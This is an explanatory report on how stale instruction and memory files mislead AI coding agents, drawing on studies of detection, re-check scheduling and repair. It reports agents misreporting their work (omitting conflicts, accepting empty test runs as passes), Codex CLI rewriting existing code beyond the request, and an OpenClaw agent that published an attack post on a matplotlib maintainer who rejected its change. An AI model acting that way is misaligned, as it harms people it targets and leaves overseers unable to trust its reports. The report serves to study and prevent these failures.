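People can also act on stale information from an AI tool. In March 2026 Amazon disclosed that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that, of several recent incidents at its online store, only this one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It attributed the scale of the problem to systems that let one user's error affect more than it should have.

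Amazon issued the statement to dispute reporting by the *Financial Times*, which Roytburg (2026) summarises in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The newspaper reported four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. It also reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical parts of the store.

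Amazon called the meeting routine and denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims. It is unclear from the public evidence how much AI tools contributed to the wider pattern. Neither account identifies which incident resulted from the wiki advice, so it would be a mistake to blame the six-hour failure on the wiki.

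By Amazon's account, human review didn't stop the stale information because the engineer acted on the tool's advice. An AI tool can use an old page to write an answer that looks current. Readers can notice the page's age if the answer links to it and gives the date somebody last confirmed it. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether its tool provided the link and date.

### Deciding what to check first

An agent with hundreds of notes can't verify all of them before each decision. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents inherited six notes and could check the sources of two. One note prohibited a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the first run, across six models, the agents made the decision that matched the outdated note in 116 of 150 cases. When the experimenter directed one of the two checks to that note, the count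 fell to 5 of 150.

A one-sentence instruction to check notes that limit a possible action worked as well as having the experimenter choose which notes to check. In a later experiment, it raised the number of decisions that fitted the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note didn't help. Dates worked in Murshed's test because the model saw both versions of a fact, but here they showed only that something had changed, which was true of several sources. Nakayashiki tested the instruction in a single invented business scenario, where the outdated note happened to forbid the most tempting action. The instruction is a sensible default for an agent that can make only a few checks, but it will miss outdated notes that don't state a limit.

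Notes are easier to check if each one records where it came from. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026) also recommends linking each note to the files as they stood when the note was written. It advises judging the risk of a note by how it will be used, since a note good enough to help explain something may not be good enough to authorise a change to a live system.

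### Choosing a re-check interval

A live check before each use is usually better than a fixed schedule when the check is cheap. Ren and Zhang compared the two on 49 tasks of ten sessions each, with changes at irregular times. Agents whose notes expired after two, three or four sessions succeeded in 80% to 82% of sessions. Agents with live checks succeeded in 91%, and each success cost about half to two-thirds as much. They also received a description of what had changed and could replay earlier actions, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

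Some facts have no cheap live check, for example because a supplier has to confirm them by email. These need a schedule. Suppose a supplier's delivery terms change at random, on average every m days, and the owner checks and corrects the agent's note every T days. The chance that the note is already wrong t days after a check is 1 − e^(−t/m). Averaging this chance over the whole interval gives the share of time that the note is stale:

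stale share = 1 − (m ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If the terms change every 50 days on average and the owner checks every 10 days, the result is 1 − 5 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 0.094, or about 9%. Checking every 30 days gives about 25%.

| Days between checks | Share of time stale | Chance of being stale just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 30 | 25% | 45% |
| 50 | 37% | 63% |

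The last column matters if the agent tends to act shortly before a check, for example if it places orders on Friday and the owner reviews the terms on Monday. Moving the check to Friday morning would help more than adding a second check at a random time.

When the interval T between checks is much shorter than m, the stale share is close to T ÷ 2m. If each check costs c and each stale day costs d, the daily total is about c ÷ T + d × T ÷ 2m, which is lowest when T = √(2mc ÷ d). If m is 50 days and a check and a stale day each cost $20, the best interval is about 10 days. If a stale day costs $2,000, the best interval falls to one day. For an action that nobody can undo, it makes more sense to confirm the fact before each use.

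The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but many don't. A price list may change every January, and a reorganisation can make dozens of notes wrong on the same day. The owner should check soon after such events, whatever the schedule. The average time between changes is also hard to estimate from a short history. Three changes in 150 days suggest an average of 50 days, but are consistent with a true average from about 17 to 240 days. Until the owner has seen more changes, a short interval between checks is safer.

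## Finding outdated lines in instruction files

An instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` usually sits beside the code it describes, so software can compare the two. Treude and Baltes (2026) did this for 356 public repositories in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. They looked for stale references, which name functions, files or other code that existed when the team first saved the instruction file but has since disappeared. They found at least one in 82 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of the 18,048 references they could check (1.27%) were stale.

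A team that has never checked its instruction files has roughly a one-in-four chance (23%) of finding a stale reference, so it is worth checking. Software is better suited to the search than a person because only 1.27% of references were stale. Someone reading line by line would pass about 78 good references for each stale one, and half of the affected repositories had only one.

### Files that nobody revises

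*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that teams never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first saving them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such files, which included settings and reusable commands as well as instructions. The history covered about 14 months, so the newest files had little time to change.

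Public projects revise their files more often. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.4% of 448 files had only one recorded change. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 unrevised files among 100 popular projects.

Shanto and colleagues point out that an unrevised file isn't necessarily outdated. "Run the tests before committing" may stay correct for years. But all 24 projects with unrevised files had kept changing their code, and two had more than 1,500 later commits (saved sets of changes). Counting the commits since an instruction file was last edited is therefore a quick way to choose which files to read first.

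Even busy teams leave outdated lines in place for weeks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe an instruction file at Supabase, a database company, that listed React 18 as the version used in the company's dashboard for 13 days after the team had moved to React 19. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Agents usually follow such lines even when the code contradicts them.

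### Checking names against the code

Treude and Baltes used DOCER, a checker that researchers had built for ordinary project documentation. One instruction file in their sample, from a project called Dagu, mentioned a function named `runDAGs`. The check has four steps:

1. Search the current instruction file for text that looks like code, such as function names and file paths. `runDAGs` fits the pattern.
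2. Search the source code as it stood when the team first saved the instruction file. `runDAGs` was there.
3. Search the current source code. `runDAGs` is gone, apparently because the team renamed it.
4. Mark the name as stale if it was present then and is absent now. Discard any name that is absent from both versions.

Both searches skip other instruction files and README files, since these may repeat the same outdated name.

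One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 unclear. The false alarms occurred because the search patterns also match ordinary English words that once appeared in the code. If the sample is typical, about 147 of the 230 flagged names are stale, which would lower the stale share from 1.27% to about 0.8%.

The check also misses some stale references. Suppose a team writes a function after creating the instruction file, mentions it in a later edit to the file and then deletes the function. The function is in neither version of the code, so the check discards its name. It also discards names that a model invented while drafting the file. A team could catch the deleted function by comparing each line with the code from when that line was last edited.

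Searching for names can't catch other errors. The outdated line about the `tests` folder in the opening example would probably pass, because the word "tests" is likely to appear elsewhere in the code. An instruction to consult the data team before changing the database mentions no code, so the check can't reveal that the team has disbanded.

### Contradictions and unexplained references

A contradiction within a file can mean that somebody updated one line and overlooked another. Dos Santos and colleagues listed six common faults, which they call configuration smells, based on 14 articles and guides. Three can help a reviewer find outdated lines: conflicting instructions, unexplained references to other documents, and files never revised after their creation.

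A small Gemini model checked each of the 100 files for conflicts, using a description of the fault and examples of correct and mistaken detections. It flagged 28 conflicts, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 (57%). In one confirmed case, a file contained an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, in a later section, an instruction to put them in `packages/components`.

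The same method found unexplained references more accurately, and 14 of its 16 flags were confirmed (87%). These references may be current, but an agent may ignore a document if nothing explains when to read it, and a reviewer can't tell whether it is still the right document. Finding unrevised files required only a count of commits. The researchers measured how many flags were correct but not how many faults the model missed, so a file with no flags may still have conflicts.

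Instruction files can also conflict with each other. Among popular repositories with instruction files, 42.2% had files in two or more formats, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in different files, and in 62 pairs (16.1%) an agent would act differently depending on which section it read. In the location-tracking project Dawarich, for example, one file specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting and the other specifies Biome. Some differences may be deliberate, since half the pairs applied to different parts of a project.

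Searching for matching headings is a poor way to find these pairs. The typical overlap between `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` was 0.93 for topics but only 0.27 for headings, on a scale where 1 means identical. Someone who corrects "Running tests" in one file may not notice "Test commands" in the other.

### A warning when the code changes

A reference checker won't flag an outdated line if the code it names has changed its behaviour but kept its name. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a script that can warn agents in this case. While building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, Vasilopoulos kept 34 documents for the agents to consult, each describing one part of the program, and a list of the source files that belonged to each part. At the start of a session, the script reads the recent commits and adds a warning to the agent's context if a part's source files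 have changed but its document has not.

Outdated documents misled the agents at least twice. In one case, the document on combat still described fields for character statistics that the project had replaced with calculated values, so the agent ran damage calculations through the old code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos caught each error in the session where it arose but had to diagnose it by hand.

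The warning shows only that a document might be outdated. Correcting a typo in the source code triggers it just as a redesign does, while changes to a source file missing from the list don't trigger it. Vasilopoulos gives no figures on how often the warnings were right. One developer, working on one project, spent one to two hours a week keeping all the documents current, which included reviewing every document every two weeks.

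### Turning rules into programs

Some rules are precise enough for a program to test. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that automatically turns them into checks. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a small program to check each rule about commands, code style or project structure. If an agent later tries to run a forbidden command, the program blocks it and displays the rule. For rules that need judgement, a model reviews the agent's changes and can only issue warnings.

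Running these checks over existing code can expose outdated rules. If most of a project's code breaks a rule, the team has probably abandoned that rule. Sharma's tool produced 788 checks for 12 projects and flagged 5,435 possible violations in code that people had already accepted. Human annotators examined 384 of these flags and judged 82.8% to be correct. When a flag is correct, the code breaks the rule, and somebody has to decide which one to change. Somebody also has to decide whether to change the rule or the command when a command is blocked.

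In 300 coding tasks, agents finished with no violations 88.3% of the time with the checks and 67.0% of the time with the instruction file alone. The comparison favours the tool because its own checks served as the measure. Sharma also generated the instruction files from the projects' existing documentation and settings, so the experiment didn't test what happens when rules become outdated. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them.

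Enforcing a stale rule can make it more harmful, because an agent may ignore an outdated line of text but can't easily get around a block. The tool also interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival tools throughout the project even if the author meant it for only one folder. A team that enforces its rules this way needs a quick way to turn off a check.

### Asking a model to audit the files

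Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command makes the model examine a project's instruction files, skills and related files. According to Anthropic, the model looks for references to missing files or commands, contradictions between files, and instructions written for older models. It reports its findings with proposed edits and changes the files only if the user asks.

Comparing instruction files with code would not reveal which lines a newer model no longer needs. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports, for example, that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

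The documentation gives no accuracy figures for the audit, and the closest evidence is discouraging. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code would raise 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to instruction files. The agents reviewed the same changes with access to the whole repository and raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. Each agent raised four or five of the 69 concerns about stale content, and none raised any of the 38 about invented files, commands or practices. In one review, OpenCode listed a reference to a non-existent folder as one of the file's strengths.

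One likely cause is that the agent loads the file under review as its own instructions. In several cases, it obeyed the rules it was meant to assess. A simple precaution is to give the file to a model as a plain document, in a session that doesn't load it as instructions.

A dedicated audit may do better than these results suggest. The agents ran their general review commands, which didn't tell them to look for stale lines, and used models that have since been replaced. The scoring method also didn't credit valid concerns that people had missed. A prompt audit is still useful for finding lines to investigate, but a report with no findings is weak evidence that a file is current.

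Human review has gaps too. In 72% of the 2,870 proposed changes that Yang and colleagues examined, nobody, human or AI, made a substantive comment on the instruction file. More than two-thirds of the proposals also changed other files, which often drew the reviewers' attention. The study included only proposals with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share without real review is probably higher outside the sample.

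### Combining the methods

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checker (Treude and Baltes) | Names of code that no longer exists | Little computing; about a third of flags are wrong or unclear | Someone who knows what replaced the code |
| Conflict search by a model (dos Santos and colleagues) | Contradictory rules in a file | One model request per file; 43% of flags are wrong | Whoever can decide which rule applies |
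| Change warning (Vasilopoulos) | Code that changed while its description did not | Upkeep of a list linking documents to code | The developer or agent starting the session |
| Executable checks (Sharma) | Rules that existing code or an agent's actions break | Writing and correcting checks; slower tasks | The team, which changes the rule or the code |
| Prompt audit (Anthropic) | Missing references, contradictions, advice for older models | One model session; unknown accuracy | The user, who accepts or rejects each edit |
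| Reading by a person | Rules that name no code, and rules nobody needs | Staff time | The file's owner |

A reference check is quick enough to run on every proposed change, and it can flag a stale name before the team accepts the change that would make it stale. People have to read the files less often. Anthropic advises users to skim their files every quarter and to update them whenever conventions change. With quarterly readings alone, a stale line would stay in use for about six weeks on average, longer than the Supabase and Codex teams took to correct theirs.

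### Whether short files help

Anthropic recommends keeping each `CLAUDE.md` file under 200 lines, partly because the model follows longer files less well. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this by telling Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, then varying the length of the file containing that instruction.

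| Lines in the file | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 65.2% |
| 250 | 67.7% |
| 500 | 64.0% |

Differences in compliance between file lengths were too small to distinguish from chance, and a further analysis favoured no effect of length by about ten to one. Moving the instruction within the file, splitting the material across several files and adding a contradictory instruction elsewhere also had no detectable effect. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar and 71% when it built a new dashboard.

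These results don't support the claim about adherence for files of up to 500 lines, but they come from one very simple instruction and mostly from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment also had a 30% chance of missing a 10-point effect of length. Some real files are far longer, including one of 1,477 lines in dos Santos and colleagues' sample.

Short files are also easier for people to check. A reviewer looking for contradictions has to compare every pair of rules, which means 190 pairs for 20 rules and 4,950 for 100. Of the files with confirmed conflicts, 81% had 200 lines or more, compared with 42% of all files in the sample. Splitting a long file into several shorter ones doesn't reduce the number of pairs if the agent still loads them all, so deleting rules the team no longer needs helps the reviewer more.

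## How agents act on outdated instructions and how to repair them

An agent that reads the code before changing it has a chance to notice that a line in its instruction file is out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to test what agents do when they have this chance.

### Coding rules that the code contradicts

Each project had three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The code followed one convention throughout, and the instruction file specified another. For example, the file might specify `print()` for reporting progress while every module used Python's logging system. Adding the feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds of convention, such as how to import modules or represent amounts of money. Each convention was specified in the file in about half of its projects and followed in the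 code in the others, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, couldn't explain the results.

The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project four times, twice with the instruction file alone and twice with an added sentence that gave the code precedence. All 320 runs were unsupervised.

Without the added sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and only 4.2% matched the code. The two agents differed more in what they told the user and what they did to existing code:

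| Without the added sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict between `CLAUDE.md` and the existing code, but it usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it named four existing modules and said they went against `CLAUDE.md` by still using logging, among other conventions. The agent treated the current code as outdated, when it was the file that needed updating. Money and configuration were the only kinds of convention for which it departed from the file in most of its choices.

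When Codex CLI rewrote existing code, it removed a median of 198 lines from 9 files. In the kanbanlite project, it replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings, as the instruction file specified. The project's tests then failed because they could no longer import `Column`. The researchers restored the original tests after every run, and these failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewritten code.

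Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials. In some trials the standard specified good practice and the code did the opposite, and in others the researchers reversed the two. Agents followed the standard even when it made their code worse, for example by storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. They were therefore not simply writing what they would have written without the standard.

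### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Developers tend to write descriptions of their code as commands, such as "Use `print()` for progress messages", and the harness then delivers the file as an instruction. Anthropic says that Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md` in a user message immediately after the system prompt. Xu and Wu found that Claude Code also introduces the file with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool.

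AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority unless an instruction grants it some. Xu and Wu argue that this protection also makes an outdated line in an agent's instructions outrank the code it once described.

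The experiment supports part of this account. The added sentence reversed most choices while the outdated file's wording and position stayed the same, so the agents' behaviour depended on their instructions about precedence. Claude Code's emphatic introduction can't be essential, since Codex CLI doesn't use one and followed the file more often.

But Xu and Wu did not vary how the file and the code reached the agents. The agents could also have favoured the file because it contains a command and the code contains only examples, even if they ranked both sources equally. A direct test would deliver the same rule as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others. A clear order to follow the code might work whatever reason the agents had for following the file.

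Mohammadi and colleagues' results make the rival explanation more plausible. Their agents followed the standard every time, even though it was in `STYLE.md`, an ordinary project file that they probably opened with the same kind of tool as the code. In a separate comparison with no standard, agents copied the better practice shown in the code in only 33% of decisions, so examples had a fairly weak influence even without a competing rule.

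Xu and Wu could reply that the task text in that comparison told agents to reread the standard, and that this instruction may have given the standard authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents favoured the standard because of its authority, its form or the order in which they read the two sources.

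*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine older models handled conflicting rules in different parts of the context. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for the highest precedence, ahead of rules in tool and skill descriptions. Placement can therefore affect which rule a model follows, but the test didn't include code that an agent had opened.

Until somebody separates these causes, an owner shouldn't assume that moving a doubtful rule from `AGENTS.md` to another document will weaken its effect. Under OpenAI's rules, coding assistants should generally follow `AGENTS.md` files, but a model that proceeds on a best guess should state its uncertainty prominently in the final answer. By that standard, Codex CLI's failure to mention the conflict is easier to fault than its decision to follow the file.

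### A test command that ran no tests

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied three outdated lines from active public projects. Each line had been correct until a team moved some code, and had then survived between 2 and 13 later edits to its file. The researchers created 22 bug-fixing tasks and ran each with the outdated line left in place, corrected or deleted. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, in 732 runs total.

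The table gives the number of runs in which the agent tried to use the old path:

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command in pyflow, a code-analysis project | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component in aghub | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code in cog, a packaging tool | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

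The `AGENTS.md` file in pyflow lists `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the team moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. An agent using the old command could mistake a failed check for a successful one:

1. The agent edits the code and runs the documented command. To shorten the output, it sends the output through `tail`, a program that displays only the last few lines.
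2. The test program, pytest, can't find the folder. It runs no tests and exits with an error.
3. `tail` displays pytest's message and finishes normally. By default, the shell reports the result of the last program in such a chain, so it reports success.
4. Claude Code records a successful call. The agent can discover the problem only by reading the message.

This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Haiku made the problem harder to spot in 16 runs by discarding the error messages.

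Agents that used the old path usually recovered, going on to run real tests in 76 of 78 runs, often after searching for the new folder. They fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs whether the command was stale, corrected or missing. In four of the eight tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical code.

Sonnet did more work with the stale command, using about 7.8 tool calls per run compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this estimate exploratory because they added the analysis after finalizing their study plan. The difference was no longer statistically clear after they corrected for the number of estimates they had made. They found no clear difference for Haiku, whose runs varied widely, or for either model on the other two lines.

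Whether an agent used an outdated path depended largely on the task. Every pyflow task ended with running tests, so the command was nearly always relevant. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report named only a general area, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. No cog task required the file that the outdated line located, so the zero in that row shows only that the line did no harm in tasks that didn't need it.

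Agents seldom told users about the problem. They used an old path in 133 runs with a stale line, but identified the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of those runs. Timing seems to have mattered. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it told the user in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vaguer, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and told the user in none of the 20 runs. The two kinds of bug report came with different bugs, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

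No agent proposed correcting the stale line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Nobody had asked them to maintain the documentation, so leaving the line alone was defensible, but the next session would start with the same outdated line.

### Why the two experiments found different harms

A missing folder produces an error, even if the shell hides it, and the agent can search for the new location. But code that follows an outdated convention often runs without error. For example, `print()` works in a project that uses logging, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider, and the outdated style stays in the finished code.

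The studies also differed in the agents they tested. All 17 test failures in Xu and Wu's experiment came from Codex CLI rewriting existing code, which Claude Code never did. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested only Claude Code, so their finding that stale lines rarely affected success may reflect the choice of agent as well as the kind of line. They also used small bugs that the projects' tests could detect, and stale lines might affect harder work differently.

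An outdated path could do more damage if it still existed. If the pyflow team had copied its tests to the new folder and left the originals in place, the old command would have run the old tests, and no missing folder would have alerted the agent. Mehtiyev and colleagues chose only cases where the old path had disappeared.

### Correcting, deleting or overriding a line

Mohammadi and colleagues compared a correct standard, no standard and a wrong one, running ten trials of each and scoring 3,385 decisions in total. The existing code showed the better practice in all three conditions. Agents followed that practice in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it.

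Correcting a stale line is still better than deleting it when somebody knows the right answer. In pyflow, deleting the test command saved Sonnet no work. It still made about 7.8 tool calls per run, as many as with the outdated command, since it first had to find the right way to test its fix. In aghub, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. Deletion makes most sense when no task needs the line or nobody can establish the current answer. Deleting a whole file to get rid of one bad line also removes the file's correct lines.

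Whoever corrects an outdated instruction has to change every copy of it. Mehtiyev and colleagues changed each mention of the old path throughout a project's instruction files. In *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, Brown (2026) describes adding a line to `CLAUDE.md` telling an agent to stop using an old memory tool. (Brown's company sells a tool for recording such decisions.) Two months later, a rules file and an automatic script still contained instructions to update that tool. The agent obeyed the newer line, but Brown could not tell why.

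Xu and Wu's added sentence works before anyone has found the outdated line. It instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With the sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and all 160 runs passed their tests. Both agents named at least one conflict in every run, but the researchers did not check whether each reply listed them all.

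| Action | What agents did | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line stale | Used the old path in 133 of 244 runs; followed the wrong standard in every decision | Everything |
| Correct it | Never used the old path; followed the correct standard in every decision | Keep the line current |
| Delete it | Used the old path in 21 of 244 runs; chose the better practice in 33% of decisions | Agents must work out the answer themselves |
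| Add the precedence sentence | Followed the code in 91.4% of choices | Correct the file; handle cases where the code is wrong |

The results come from different tasks, so the percentages don't show whether the sentence works better or worse than correction or deletion. Nobody has tested the sentence on outdated commands or paths, which its wording about conventions may not cover.

Xu and Wu put the sentence in the user-level instruction file, which applies to every project on one computer. A team would need to add it for each developer and on every server that runs agents. Someone reading only the project's files wouldn't see it, so the inventory's list of loaded files should include the user-level file. The sentence doesn't remove the outdated line, and an agent without the sentence will probably follow that line, so teams should use the reported conflicts to correct it.

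### When the file is right and the code is old

Suppose a team is halfway through replacing `print()` with logging. It has updated `CLAUDE.md` to require logging, but most modules still use `print()`. The file describes what the team wants, but the precedence sentence could make the agent add more of the `print()` calls the team is trying to remove. Brown raises this case, quoting the writer Andreas Rau, and notes that Xu and Wu didn't test it.

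Part of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of what agents do without the sentence. The standard specified good practice, the code did the opposite, and the agents followed the standard. They would probably make the right choice during a migration too.

The effect of the sentence is less certain. In Xu and Wu's projects, the feature requests did not mention conventions, so an agent saw a disagreement without being told which side was newer. If all the existing code used the old convention, an agent given the sentence would probably copy that convention. In a half-finished migration, the code contains both conventions, and an agent could not use the sentence to choose between them.

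Brown suggests adding a line to the project file that gives the file precedence on logging until the migration ends. But that line would contradict the general sentence, and Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Writing the exception into the general sentence may be safer, for example by giving the code precedence unless the project file lists a migration in progress. Neither wording has been tested. Either way, the exception needs an owner and an end date, because it will become stale when the migration finishes.

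An owner who adds the sentence should also state that it doesn't override rules on security, privacy or permissions. If a file forbids writing customers' email addresses to logs and an old module logs them anyway, the error is in the module. Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions, which an agent can check against the code, from rules such as "Run the tests before you commit", which it should follow.

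### Deciding which lines to repair first

When somebody knows the correct path or command, the repair is a one-line edit and should happen at once. Ranking matters when a team has a long list of doubtful lines and must investigate which side of each conflict is right. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat an outdated line as a debt on which every session that uses it pays interest:

weekly cost = sessions per week that act on the line × average cost each time

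These invented figures show how the calculation can change the order of work:

| Outdated line | Sessions per week | Cost each time | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command with an old folder | 200 | $0.10 in extra tool calls | $20 |
| `print()` in a project that uses logging | 40 | $5 of a reviewer's time | $200 |
| Money as floating-point numbers | 2 | $400 in accounting corrections | $800 |
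| Location of a file no task needs | 0 | Not applicable | $0 |

The most frequently used line is far from the most expensive here, but the $0.10 covers only the extra tool calls. If one empty test run in 1,000 let through a fault that cost $5,000, the average cost per run would rise by $5, and the test command would cost $1,020 a week. Rare but serious failures can therefore determine the order, so a team should estimate them separately from routine delays.

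Repair time also matters. If the team needs eight hours to work out how it should store money, that repair saves $100 a week for each hour spent. If it can settle the logging rule in half an hour, that repair saves $400 a week per hour and should come first, unless the money error could cause harm the team can't reverse.

Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the effect of using a stale line, but not how often agents use such lines in ordinary work. They suggest starting with commands that most tasks share, especially those that check every fix. A team can estimate how often its own agents use stale lines by searching their logs for the outdated path or command. Searching for the instruction file's name would find few of these uses, because agents cited the file before first using the old path in only 2 of 133 runs. For a coding convention, the team can count how often recent changes follow the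 old rule.

### Why passing tests and final replies can mislead reviewers

In Xu and Wu's experiment, 143 of the 160 runs without the precedence sentence passed every test, although agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Tests check what a program does, and code that follows the wrong convention often still behaves correctly. In pyflow, the final code could be correct and identical across all three versions of the line, so even a reviewer who read the change carefully couldn't tell that an agent had first run an empty test.

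Final replies were no more dependable. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code named a conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but each project contained four or five conflicts and naming one was enough to count. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, it used an old path in 71 runs and identified the outdated line in only 17 of them. A reviewer therefore can't treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the file is current. A warning can also lead to the wrong repair if the agent describes the current code as the mistake.

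The log of tool calls contains better evidence, such as references to paths that don't exist, test runs that executed no tests, and searches that begin just after a documented command fails. Large deletions in files unrelated to the request are another warning sign, visible in the change itself.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest building some of these checks into the harness, though they haven't tested them. The harness could flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file, and treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The shell setting `pipefail` would make the chain of commands in pyflow report pytest's error even when `tail` succeeds. Agents could also propose a correction to the instruction file whenever they work around a missing path, so a person can approve the edit before the next session loads the outdated line.

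## Controlling changes to identity files

An identity file affects everything an agent does. Nous Research advises owners to put an instruction in `SOUL.md` if it should apply everywhere, and in `AGENTS.md` if it belongs to one project. OpenClaw's guide to `SOUL.md` recommends using it for tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and bluntness. The methods for finding stale lines in instruction files are of little use here, because software can check a test command against the code but has nothing to check "have strong opinions" against.

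Some designs invite the agent to edit its own identity file. The reason given in OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md` is that the agent starts each session afresh, so it has to read and update its files to carry anything forward. The file also tells the agent to inform the user when it edits `SOUL.md`. The developers also wanted agents with more character. A December 2025 note on a rewrite of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025) and its other templates described a new `IDENTITY.md` that "frames identity as discovery".

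### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to Shambaugh's personal blog, The Shamblog, matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions and had set that task aside for beginners. After the rejection, a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026).

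Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published their explanation and the agent's `SOUL.md` in a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work and manage its own scheduled tasks. They described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without consulting them.

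The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days without explaining why.

The `SOUL.md` file included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when the two headings were added or changed. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

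### Who wrote the combative lines

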